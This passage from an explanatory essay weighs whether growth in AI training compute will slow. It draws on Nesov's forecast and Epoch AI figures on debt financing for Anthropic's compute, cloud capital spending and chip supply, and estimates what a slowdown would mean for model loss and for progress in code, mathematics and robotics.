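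The slowdown could be milder than this. Chipmakers could accept lower profits, though Nesov estimates that this would shorten the 22 years by only about three. The largest companies will also grow richer over two decades. To account for that, he moved the date from 2050 to about 2045, which implies growth of roughly 1.55-fold a year. But if spending on chips levels off, spending on chip research probably will too, and then even 1.4-fold a year could be too high.

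Events in 2026 have weakened the financial part of the argument, at least for the near term. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced the project in November 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Investors lent much of the money against Anthropic's future lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

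These loans show that investors will pay for the next expansion, but they are weaker evidence that investors would pay for one ten times larger. Guarantees from suppliers also leave several companies exposed to the same risk. The large cloud companies are nearing the limit of what they can pay for from income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

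Spending on computing power shows no sign of levelling off. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure during the year and still not meet demand. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour on a chip has risen by about 30% in 2026, so a fixed budget buys roughly a quarter less computing than before.

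Chip supply may become a limit before money does. New computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant further slowdown. The record for the largest single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and increased it fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, keeping up fourfold growth would require total capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even constant spending would add chips,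 and researchers could keep improving models with the chips they have.

A slowdown in compute growth would affect compute-limited tasks first because most of their gains come from more compute. At 1.4-fold annual growth, a developer would have 2.7 times as much compute after three years instead of 64 times. In the Chinchilla example with growing text, the loss would fall by 0.026 instead of 0.082, a difference of 0.056. For a developer who had already spent three years with frozen text, the loss would fall by 0.006 instead of 0.015 over the next three, a difference of 0.009. The slowdown would affect games, mathematics and code in two ways, since their developers also use compute to generate practice.

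Robot companies could keep paying people to record new tasks, so robots might catch up somewhat. Robotics would still be affected, because world models and automatic labelling also need chips. Using existing chips better could reduce the effect on agents that are already trained. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Nesov's expectation would look wrong if the largest training systems were still growing more than threefold a year in 2030. If he is right, the first public sign will probably be that laboratories' computing power grows no faster than total chip production. After that, mathematics and code will probably improve less than tasks for which people are still collecting new data.
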